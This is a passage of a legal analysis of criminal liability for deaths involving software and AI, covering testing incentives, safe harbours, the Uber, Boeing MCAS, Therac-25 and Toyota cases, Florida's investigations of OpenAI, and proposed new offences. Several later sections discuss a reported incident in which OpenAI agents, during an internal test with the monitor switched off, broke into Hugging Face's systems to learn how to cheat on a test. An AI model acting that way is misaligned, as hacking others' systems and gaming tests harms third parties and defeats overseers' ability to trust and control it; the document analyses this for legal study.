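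A bad test result can turn a generic risk into a specific one. Suppose the tester reported that the controller misread frozen sensors and caused a blackout in 4 of 50 simulated ice storms, and a manager at the grid operator read the report but installed the update anyway. The manager then knew that each such storm had roughly an 8% chance of causing a blackout, and the charge could rise from negligence to recklessness. The tester and the supervisor would find it easier to defend themselves, since the tester had done its job and the supervisor had never seen the report. If the developer also received the report and released the update anyway, it would be in much the same position as the manager.

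Tests can help prove causation too. If engineers replay the storm 100 times with the previous version of the controller and the power stays on every time, this is good evidence that the update caused the blackout. It doesn't prove that all 60 patients would have lived without the blackout, as some may already have been close to death.

A pass is weaker evidence than the grid operator would like. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 simulated nights without a failure rule out only a failure rate above about one in 1,000 nights. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

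1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%.

If none of the simulated nights included freezing rain, passing the test is almost no evidence that the controller can handle it. A manager who knew only that an independent tester had passed the controller was probably not grossly careless. That judgment would change if the manager had chosen the test conditions and left out freezing rain to save money.

The tester could say that it simulated all the weather conditions listed in its contract. But a competent tester in a region with cold winters would probably have noticed that ice was missing. Noting this in one sentence of the report would have protected the tester and warned everyone else.

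Following industry custom isn't always enough either. In a classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost coal barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews could have heard the forecast and taken shelter, but the tugs' owner hadn't supplied any, and few other owners did. The court still held the tugs unseaworthy, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new precaution.

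Choi applies the same principle to AI, but also suggests that, while methods are changing so fast, courts might do better to judge developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors and lawyers. This would protect a developer who used an unusual but respectable method, though Choi would still hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices. The standard seems too lenient for power grids, because if only a handful of companies make the controllers, they could create a custom by all neglecting the same precaution.

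### Reasons not to test

If knowledge can incriminate a company, the company has a reason not to test. A company that finds a flaw has to fix it or risk a charge of recklessness, but if nobody runs the test, the company can say it didn't know. Under the English ruling in *Rose*, a danger that only the missing test would have revealed doesn't count as obvious. Users have a similar incentive. The House of Lords has heard evidence that people may avoid finding out what a learning system is doing because knowing less lets them deny more.

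American law partly addresses developers who avoid testing. Prosecutors can prove a guilty state of mind by showing wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. Just Security warns that developers who suppress internal warnings may expose themselves to prosecution, and recommends risk assessment and transparency as the best protection. But it is hard to prove why somebody didn't run a test. A manager who was afraid of the result can say there was no time or money. A company might also run the test but send the results only to its lawyers, hoping to keep the results out of court.

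Compulsory testing removes most of the advantage a company gains from not knowing about a risk, because the law can then punish the company for skipping the test, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Abbott and Sarch suggest a new law might criminalise failing to design, test, deploy, train and monitor AI responsibly. In the grid case, such an offence could be far easier to prove than manslaughter. If the rules required a test with frozen sensors, the prosecutor might only have to show that the company responsible hadn't run one.

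A vague duty to test "responsibly" would let companies choose easy tests, so the law or a standard would have to list the most important test conditions. The tester should also send its results directly to a regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would require of verifiers.

Whoever writes the list might not think of ice either. Abbott and Sarch discuss holding a "Responsible Person" liable for harm that nobody else can be blamed for. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. This would fill the responsibility gap, but if the manufacturer had taken every reasonable precaution, a conviction would punish somebody who had done nothing wrong, the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

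### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. Other safe harbours reward compliance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many claims under state law that the device was unsafe.

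There is a good argument for extending this idea to criminal negligence. If the state tells a company how to test a controller and the company does so honestly, it seems unfair for the state to then prosecute it for not doing more. A safe harbour also makes testing more attractive, because a company that passes gains legal protection and one that fails can fix the flaw before anyone gets hurt.

Treating compliance with a standard as automatic proof of reasonable care would protect companies even when the standard has a gap. If the standard didn't mention freezing rain, the developer, the adapting firm and the grid operator could all have followed it, and none of them would be held responsible for the 60 deaths. Companies would also have little legal reason to do more than the standard required, and a strong reason to lobby for an easy one. It therefore seems better to treat compliance as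 Choi does, as persuasive evidence but not automatic proof.

If legislators do want a safe harbour from prosecution, they could keep it narrow. It might cover only the version tested, under the conditions of the test, and only if the company had disclosed everything it knew. The protection would end once the company learned of a new danger. Under this rule, the adapting firm would be safe from prosecution if the controller had passed a thorough ice-storm test and then failed in an ice storm. The grid operator would lose its protection if substation staff had reported frozen sensors a week earlier and managers had ignored the report. The families could still sue for damages, because the safe harbour doesn't have to cover civil claims.

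## What have prosecutors done after software contributed to deaths?

Criminal negligence law matters to companies only if prosecutors use it. Three well-documented cases involve a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and a Florida university shooting whose suspect had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. By early December 2026, prosecutors had not won a conviction for causing a death against any company or anyone who built or operated the software.

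| Case | Deaths | Defendant | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 | Safety driver | Negligent homicide | Pleaded guilty to endangerment, probation |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 | Boeing | Conspiracy to defraud the United States | Charge dismissed after a settlement |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 346 | Former chief technical pilot | Wire fraud | Acquitted |
| Florida State University, 2025 | 2 | No charge against OpenAI or its staff | None | Investigation open |

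These three cases can't show how often prosecutors bring charges, because nobody keeps a complete list of deaths to which software contributed. When a car speeds up by itself or a pump gives the wrong dose, the police may blame the driver or the nurse and never look at the code. The three cases are also famous partly because prosecutors took an interest in them.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

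The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and kept switching. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

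The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. A car braking hard from that speed on a dry road stops in about 28 metres. But the software predicted an imminent crash only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away. Even then, braking hard at once would have cut the speed at impact to under 20 miles per hour. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so that the car wouldn't brake sharply for false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its computer was driving. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

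Uber had some warning that its testing was going badly. Its cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, though in most of these another vehicle had hit the Uber car. A few days before she died, an operations manager named Robbie Miller emailed executives that the cars were routinely in accidents and that some safety drivers seemed poorly trained. Uber had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one. A second person might have noticed that the driver was looking away from the road. The cars had cameras pointed at the drivers, but supervisors seldom checked the footage.

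Vasquez's phone was streaming a television talent show during the drive. Police calculated from the video that she had looked away from the road for nearly a third of the trip, including most of the last few seconds. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at a work device.

The NTSB concluded in November 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about their lapses of attention. It found that Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there contributed too. The NTSB investigates to prevent accidents, and it did not decide whether anybody had committed a crime.

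By then the criminal case against Uber was over. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a road safety campaign, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, as Bo also notes, that county ended its investigation of the company. Its prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" but didn't explain her reasoning in detail. She decided this eight months before the NTSB published its conclusions about Uber's safety culture. She may have already seen much of the evidence, but the public couldn't compare her reasons with it.

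A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. No one else faced charges.

The case against Vasquez was reasonable, because watching the road was her whole job and Uber's rules banned using a phone while driving. She was also the easiest person to blame, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone". The case against Uber would have rested on the combined effect of its decisions. Switching off the automatic braking was defensible as long as an alert human could brake instead. But Uber then removed the second crew member and hardly checked whether the remaining one was alert, so the public's safety depended on one person whose attention was very likely to drift.

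A jury might have called that ordinary carelessness, because Uber did train its drivers and none of its test cars had killed anyone before. Still, if the driver's lapse deserved a trial, prosecutors arguably should have at least published their reasons for not charging the company.

### What MCAS did, and who knew

The Boeing case involved far more deaths, and prosecutors did charge the company. The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX's engines were bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some conditions. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving part of the tail.

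The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS would push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this, MCAS could push it down again five seconds later. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar sensor failure in March 2019, killing 157.

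A US House committee later found early warnings inside Boeing. In 2012 a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Both had identified part of the actual danger rather than a generic risk.

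There was more warning before the second crash than before the first. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft had the same problem and survived after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. After the crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In an internal analysis from December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

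The design passed partly because Boeing did much of the checking. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to inspect every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. It had delegated most of the MAX's certification work this way by late 2016. Those employees often know the aircraft better than any official could, but Boeing paid their salaries and was in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Congress tightened the rules in 2020. Delegation also complicates a prosecution, because a company can argue that the regulator accepted the design, even if the company's own employees approved it.

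### Why fraud and not the deaths?

The criminal charge concerned the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, a small group that decided how much extra training pilots would need before flying the MAX. Judge Higginson explained in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2023) that the group first understood that MCAS would operate only in unusual high-speed turns, at between 0.6 and 0.8 times the speed of sound. It therefore provisionally approved Level B training, which pilots can do on a tablet. Boeing then changed the design so that MCAS could operate at speeds as low as 0.2 times the speed of sound, including during take-off and landing, and withheld this from the group.

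The group's final report therefore didn't mention MCAS and required only Level B training. More intensive training in a full flight simulator could have cost tens of millions of dollars more. Airlines around the world followed the report. Boeing also left MCAS out of its manuals, so most pilots didn't know the system existed before the first crash, according to Michigan Public (2021).

In January 2021, after a two-year investigation, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day, the department agreed to postpone the prosecution and eventually drop it if Boeing met certain conditions. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. The department added that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Other Boeing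 employees had told the FAA officials responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness about the expanded range of MCAS.

This last point helps explain the narrow charge. Prosecutors could prove that Boeing had misled one part of the FAA, but a manslaughter case would have raised the awkward question of what the rest of the FAA knew and why it had approved the design.

Other features of American law probably discouraged a manslaughter charge. The United States has no general federal crime of corporate manslaughter, and both crashes happened abroad. A federal law on ship deaths punishes officers and owners even for negligence, but it doesn't cover aircraft. To prove the conspiracy, prosecutors had to show an agreement to obstruct a government agency by deceit. They didn't have to show that the deceit killed anyone or that the software was badly designed.

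As a result, no criminal court examined the decision to rely on one sensor. Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the design of MCAS, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and the lack of information for pilots. The fraud charge covered only the lack of information, and only part of it.

A judge did consider causation when the families sought the rights that federal law gives to crime victims. To get them, the families had to show that Boeing's crime had directly harmed the people on board, which the Justice Department at first disputed. The families argued that an honest account of MCAS would have led to training that prevented the crashes. After a two-day hearing in 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for them. The ruling let them take part in the case, but it wasn't a conviction for the deaths, which would have required proof beyond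 reasonable doubt.

Boeing's 2021 settlement came to about $2.5 billion. Roughly 70% compensated airlines whose aircraft couldn't fly, and 20% went to the families of the 346 people who died. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million. This equaled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, so the penalty included no additional amount for the deaths.

### One pilot on trial

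Prosecutors charged only one individual, Mark Forkner, who had been the MAX's chief technical pilot. In 2016, after flying a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on six counts of fraud.

Before the trial, Judge O'Connor dismissed two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts because MCAS, as software, wasn't a "part" under that law. A criminal statute written for physical objects can therefore fail to cover code. The other four counts alleged that Forkner had cheated Boeing's airline customers by misleading the FAA.

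Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. The verdict shows only that the prosecutors hadn't proved fraud, not that he had told the FAA everything. The word "unknowingly" probably weakened their case. The result is still strange, because Boeing had admitted to committing a crime through two employees, and no employee was ever convicted of it.

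### How the Boeing case ended

The agreement with Boeing was due to expire on January 7, 2024. Two days earlier, a panel blew off the side of another 737 MAX in flight. The accident drew attention to how well Boeing was keeping its promises, although it had nothing to do with MCAS. In May 2024 the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July, but Judge O'Connor rejected the deal in December.

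The two sides then agreed to avoid a trial. The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) raised the total penalty to $487.2 million, the legal maximum, of which Boeing had already paid half. Boeing also promised $444.5 million for the families and at least $455 million for its safety, quality and compliance programmes. It again admitted that its conduct had broken the law. In return, the department asked the court to drop the charge.

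O'Connor did so in November 2025, apparently with great reluctance. He had earlier called Boeing's crime the "deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), whose author represents the families. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". But he said he had no authority to reject it, since American prosecutors, not judges, decide whom to prosecute.

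The families appealed. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* that the department had consulted them sufficiently and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review the dismissal itself. The court refused to rehear the case in May, according to Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. By September, AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* described the criminal case as over. Each victim's estate gets an equal share of the new fund, about $1.3 million.

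The department can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement during its two-year term. But when it found Boeing in breach of the earlier agreement, it settled again.

Lawyers have accused Boeing of negligence mainly in civil courts, and Boeing has settled most of those claims. In May 2026 a Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to TAG24's *Boeing goes on trial again with case of UN worker killed*. The award is more than thirty times an estate's share of the new victims' fund.

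### Therac-25 and Toyota

In an older case, nobody seems to have faced prosecution. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and at least three died. One of the faults appeared only when an operator corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but part of the machine kept the old setting. Earlier models had physical safety devices that would have stopped the beam, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 because it trusted the software.

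After the first complaints, the manufacturer told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. A prosecutor today would probably start with those assurances, because they came after warnings from people who had seen the injuries. At the time, the victims or their families sued and settled, and regulators in the United States and Canada forced the manufacturer to fix the machine.

Toyota's case ended much like Boeing's. NASA had found no electronic cause for sudden acceleration in Toyota's cars, but in 2013 an Oklahoma jury held the company liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified about flaws in the code. In 2014 federal prosecutors charged Toyota with one count of wire fraud over floor mats and sticking pedals, not software. Toyota admitted misleading customers about them, paid $1.2 billion and avoided trial. The court dismissed the charge in 2017.

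The only person to go to prison was a driver, Koua Fong Lee. His Toyota hit another car in Minnesota in 2006, killing three people. It was an older model with a mechanical throttle, so software was probably not the cause. Lee insisted he had been braking, but a jury convicted him of vehicular homicide before anyone had properly examined the car. He spent more than two years in prison before the news about Toyota led a judge to order a new trial, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

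Prosecutors charged both Boeing and Toyota with fraud. That makes sense, since a false statement leaves a record and a jury can understand it without expert help. But a company that designs something carelessly and describes it honestly may face little risk of this kind of charge.

### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

The third case involves a learned system, and the most important facts are still allegations. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, with murder and attempted murder.

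Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a general investigation of OpenAI on April 9, 2026. It covered children's safety and national security as well as the FSU shooting, according to WUSF's *Florida AG James Uthmeier launches probe into OpenAI* (2026). He opened a criminal investigation later that month. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT what gun and ammunition to use, whether a gun would be useful at short range, and when and where he would find the most potential victims. He said prosecutors had told him that if ChatGPT were a person, "we would be charging them with murder", but admitted that this was "uncharted territory" (Los Angeles Times' *Florida’s attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*).

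OpenAI denied responsibility. It said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and hadn't encouraged anything illegal. The company also said it had volunteered information to the police.

Uthmeier's comparison with a person is weaker than it sounds. A person who answered those questions would be guilty of aiding a murder only if they understood the plan and meant to assist it. A gun shop employee who explained which ammunition fits a pistol would normally have done nothing wrong. Nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee read Ikner's conversation before the shooting or wanted the shooting to happen.

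Ikner could have found each answer online, which makes it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused the deaths. But OpenAI's reply doesn't settle whether the company should have designed ChatGPT to detect the combination of questions. A question about the busiest time on a campus is ordinary, but it looks very different after several questions about guns. Developers can test whether a chatbot detects such combinations by running whole conversations that gradually become more alarming.

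Legal experts told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by NDTV, that negligence or recklessness were the most plausible charges. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risks and didn't take them seriously enough. AFP added that courts often treat such charges as misdemeanours. Under Florida law, however, killing by "culpable negligence" is manslaughter, which is a felony.

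So far the public doesn't know what OpenAI knew. Florida's prosecutors have demanded its policies and training materials on threats of violence and on reporting crimes, which might contain the kind of evidence Tokson described. The case could be serious if the documents show that staff tested ChatGPT with conversations like Ikner's, saw it fail and released it anyway. If staff tested for this and fixed most of the failures, it would be hard to call the company grossly careless. Even with strong evidence of carelessness, prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI legally caused the deaths, even though another person chose to commit the murders.

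### The civil suit and the injunction

On June 1, while the criminal investigation was still open, Uthmeier's office filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes it as the first by any state. The suit accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Facts like these could also support a criminal charge, but no court has found the allegations to be true.

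On September 28, Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. It would also ban the company from describing ChatGPT as safer or more reliable than it is.

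The first demand would in effect have a state judge, rather than a legislature, require approval before a model is developed. The judge would have to decide who was qualified to approve a model and what tests it had to pass. Standards committees and Congress have struggled with these questions for years. An order might also affect people outside Florida, because OpenAI doesn't train separate models for the state.

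Uthmeier relied partly on OpenAI's own words. Altman had called for the industry to slow down, and the motion argues that AI companies "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". It also cites the Hugging Face break-in. These show that OpenAI was aware of a general risk, but they are much weaker evidence that it knew ChatGPT might help somebody plan a shooting.

The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) reports that the motion calls OpenAI "grossly negligent". The phrase resembles the test for a crime, but in a civil motion it is only an accusation. Uthmeier, a Republican who was running for election in November, had political reasons to use strong language. OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, and wanted rules for the whole industry.

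Victims and their families have brought their own suits in federal court. In October, OpenAI argued that it wasn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT wasn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). On November 25, it asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

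By early December there was no report of a criminal charge against OpenAI or its employees, or of a ruling on the injunction. Uthmeier had called for a new law to punish companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, which suggests he had some doubt that existing law was enough.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to a different complaint about OpenAI. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged the account of the alleged shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, in 2025 but hadn't told the police about the threats. In February 2026 Canadian regulators called on the company to change how it handles such threats, and it agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police.

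The main complaint in Florida is about what ChatGPT told a user, while the one in Tumbler Ridge is about what the company did after a user had come to its attention. The Tumbler Ridge complaint is closer to ordinary negligence, because a court could ask what the company had learned, who decided against calling the police, and why, without needing to understand how the model works.

A Canadian prosecutor would have to identify a legal duty that OpenAI had neglected. Flagging an account doesn't prove that anyone recognised an imminent attack, and the police might not have been able to prevent the attack even if they had known.

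It isn't clear how readily a company should report users to the police. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 50 are planning a shooting. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others would flag 45 people planning shootings and about 50,000 innocent people. Giving the police every name would make the real threats hard to find and put many innocent people, such as novelists, under suspicion. Human reviewers could narrow the list, but they would make mistakes too. A decision not to report one ambiguous conversation may therefore be reasonable even if a shooting follows, but a company would find it much harder to defend having no procedure for making that decision.

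OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he used ChatGPT to describe violent plans against a former partner, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. This helps OpenAI by showing that it acts on some threats, but a prosecutor could also cite it and ask why the company didn't do the same in another case.

American prosecutors have begun to ask for clearer rules. On December 3, 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including all five New York City district attorneys. They want chatbots to refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun. When a user combines an interest in firearms with violent or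 suicidal intent, they want the chatbot to enter a crisis mode that the user can't escape by calling the conversation role play. They want people to review high-risk conversations and refer serious threats to the police or to mental health teams. They also want companies to publish their firearms policies in one place and keep auditing them.

The group complained that OpenAI had no policy requiring it to alert the police when users reveal plans to hurt others. Its letters create no legal duty, and no court has endorsed the five safeguards as the standard of care. But the letters could matter in a later trial because, as in the Knoller dog case, warnings can help prove that a defendant knew of a danger. An AI company will find it harder to tell a jury that it had never considered a specific danger if 21 prosecutors had sent it a letter describing that danger and some ways to reduce it.

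## What new criminal offences have been proposed?

Existing crimes have been a poor fit for deaths and damage involving software, so legislators and lawyers have proposed new ones. The proposals differ most in what a prosecutor would have to prove. Some would require proof that an AI system caused harm, while others would require only proof of danger, a missing licence or a false statement.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test case for the proposed offences because OpenAI's agents acted without orders during an internal test and nobody was hurt. A new offence normally can't apply to past conduct, so the question is whether each one would have covered the break-in if it had already been law. An offence that wouldn't have covered it isn't necessarily a bad one, since legislators may want to reserve criminal convictions for cases in which people die.

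| Proposal or law | What the prosecutor must prove | Who could be guilty | Would it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe's failure to prevent harm | The company's AI system caused enough harm | Company | Only if the harm threshold is low |
| Diamantis's attribution rule | The AI's conduct matches an existing crime | Company | Perhaps, as hacking |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | The company's chatbot took part in a crime | Company | Probably not |
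| Italy's planned offence | Missing safety measures created a concrete danger | Depends on the decree | Probably not |
| Singapore committee's omission offence | Someone knowingly failed to take reasonable steps | Person in charge of the program | Perhaps |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Someone built a forbidden or unlicensed system | Decision-makers, other staff and company | Probably |
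| Jayapal's charters | An executive signed a false statement | Executive | Only if an executive lied |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A company gave false or incomplete safety information | Company and some managers | No, it covers only vehicles |

### Failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposal, published in August 2026, adapts a British offence created by section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud if somebody associated with it, such as an employee, commits fraud to benefit it. The prosecutor doesn't have to show that any director knew about the fraud. The organisation avoids conviction if it proves it had reasonable procedures for preventing fraud.

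Slabe would put an AI system in the employee's place. The prosecutor would have to prove that the system's conduct caused harm above a level set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. If several managers had each made a small mistake, the company would have to defend all the mistakes together.

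Slabe's definition of deployment includes running a system inside the company, so an internal test would count. The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. Slabe doesn't suggest a figure, and if legislators borrowed California's threshold for catastrophic risk, the break-in would fall far below it. Slabe wants a criminal court to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable, but no court would hear the case if the threshold were that high. A much lower one might turn ordinary software failures into crimes. Legislators could instead count breaking into somebody else's computers as a harm in itself, whatever the damage cost to repair.

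If the case reached court, OpenAI could say that it had put the agents in isolated machines and was testing what they could do. The prosecutor would reply that the monitor was off and that testing had continued despite several warnings. OpenAI would probably struggle to show due diligence.

The words "developed and deployed" exclude companies that did only one of the two. In the hypothetical blackout, the grid operator had bought its controller from someone else, so the operator would escape liability however carelessly it had installed the update. Changing "and" to "or" would fix this, though the court would then have to judge each company's precautions separately.

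The most serious objection is that the offence reverses the burden of proof. Slabe acknowledges that it is in substance a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove it was careful. If jurors think there is a 45% chance that the company took reasonable care, they would have to acquit in an ordinary negligence prosecution, because they have far more than a reasonable doubt, but they would convict under Slabe's offence.

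Slabe replies that the company holds the evidence, which is a good reply when only the developer has the transcripts, the alerts and the records of who decided what. Some laws also already put the burden of proof on the defendant. In Britain, an employer charged with breaking workplace safety law often has to prove that it wasn't reasonably practicable to do more. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the US Supreme Court let states make defendants prove some defences, as long as the state proves every element of the crime.

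Legislators could also compromise by requiring the company to produce evidence of its precautions, and the prosecutor to then prove beyond reasonable doubt that those precautions were inadequate. This would still bring the company's records into court. Slabe's version seems acceptable for convicting a company, which can't go to prison, but would be a poor basis for imprisoning an engineer.

### Treating an AI system as an employee

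Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would extend an existing rule instead of creating a new crime. The rule, *respondeat superior*, makes companies guilty of their employees' crimes under American law. According to Slabe, the proposal would also treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own if the company controlled the system and benefited from what it did.

American law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI's agents did roughly that. OpenAI could have switched them off, which is probably enough control for this purpose. It's less clear that OpenAI benefited, because many of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to cheat on a test, and a test is less useful to OpenAI once its own models have cheated on it.

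One of Slabe's three objections is that the rule ignores precautions. American judges can reduce a company's fine if it had an effective compliance programme, but the conviction remains.

Slabe also objects that an AI system has no state of mind, and most serious crimes require one. Diamantis would let courts infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe thinks such a pattern could be hard to prove, and points to METR's account of how complex and expensive the investigation would be. The evidence from July was unusually good, because many agents joined the attack and wrote down their reasons. But a court could treat the attack as a single episode, and a defence lawyer would point to the agents that read the same messages and declined to join.

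The remaining objection to Diamantis's rule is that prosecutors would still have to fit what the AI did to the definition of an existing crime. This is fairly easy for hacking but much harder for a program that prescribes a lethal dose, because the matching crime is manslaughter and nobody has settled what would count as gross negligence by a program. The rule therefore seems better suited to crimes like hacking and fraud than to careless killing. Slabe's offence avoids the problem by starting with the harm.

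### Practical control over a chatbot

On September 8, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a plan to punish companies whose chatbots take part in, facilitate or contribute to crimes. According to Infobae, it would cover any company with practical control over the design, training, deployment or safety settings of a system available in Florida, including social media platforms that use somebody else's chatbot. The penalties would be large fines, payments to victims, supervision by a court-appointed monitor, and suspension of the company's business in the state.

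Assigning responsibility by practical control is a sensible way to deal with long chains of companies. A firm that retrains a model and switches off its refusals couldn't blame the original developer, and the developer couldn't avoid responsibility by selling through a partner. But several companies may control different parts of the same system. If the developer trained the model and a platform chose its safety settings, lawmakers would need to specify whether each is responsible only for the part it controlled.

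Uthmeier had no text for the bill when he announced it. He left several questions open, including when a chatbot has "participated" in a crime. His office's investigation of OpenAI has grown to include the murders of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida in April 2026. According to court records, the suspect asked ChatGPT three days earlier how to dispose of a human body. If answering such a question counts as participation, a company could be guilty because its chatbot gave a criminal an ordinary answer to a question that a crime novelist might also ask. The offence would be much fairer if the prosecutor also had to show that the company had neglected a reasonable safeguard.

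The plan would probably not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, because a model in an internal test may not be available to anyone in Florida. Uthmeier was also thinking of chatbots that help human criminals, and in this case no human had committed a crime that the agents could have helped with.

### Creating a danger

Some proposals would make it a crime to create danger through AI even if nobody is hurt, as is already the case with dangerous driving. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 took effect that October and required the government to write, within a year, one or more offences for people who make, sell or professionally use AI and fail to adopt or update safety measures. The failure would have to create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security, and negligence would be enough.

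A danger is "concrete" if somebody was actually at risk in the circumstances. Connecting an untested grid controller to a city on a freezing night would probably qualify, but leaving it switched off in a warehouse would not. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the missing safety measure caused any particular death, a requirement that often defeats manslaughter charges. The break-in would probably fall outside the offence, unless somebody's safety had depended on the servers involved.

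The Italian law sets only the outline. It requires the government to consider how much control the accused actually had over the system, but companies can't know exactly what would be criminal until a decree or standard lists the safety measures.

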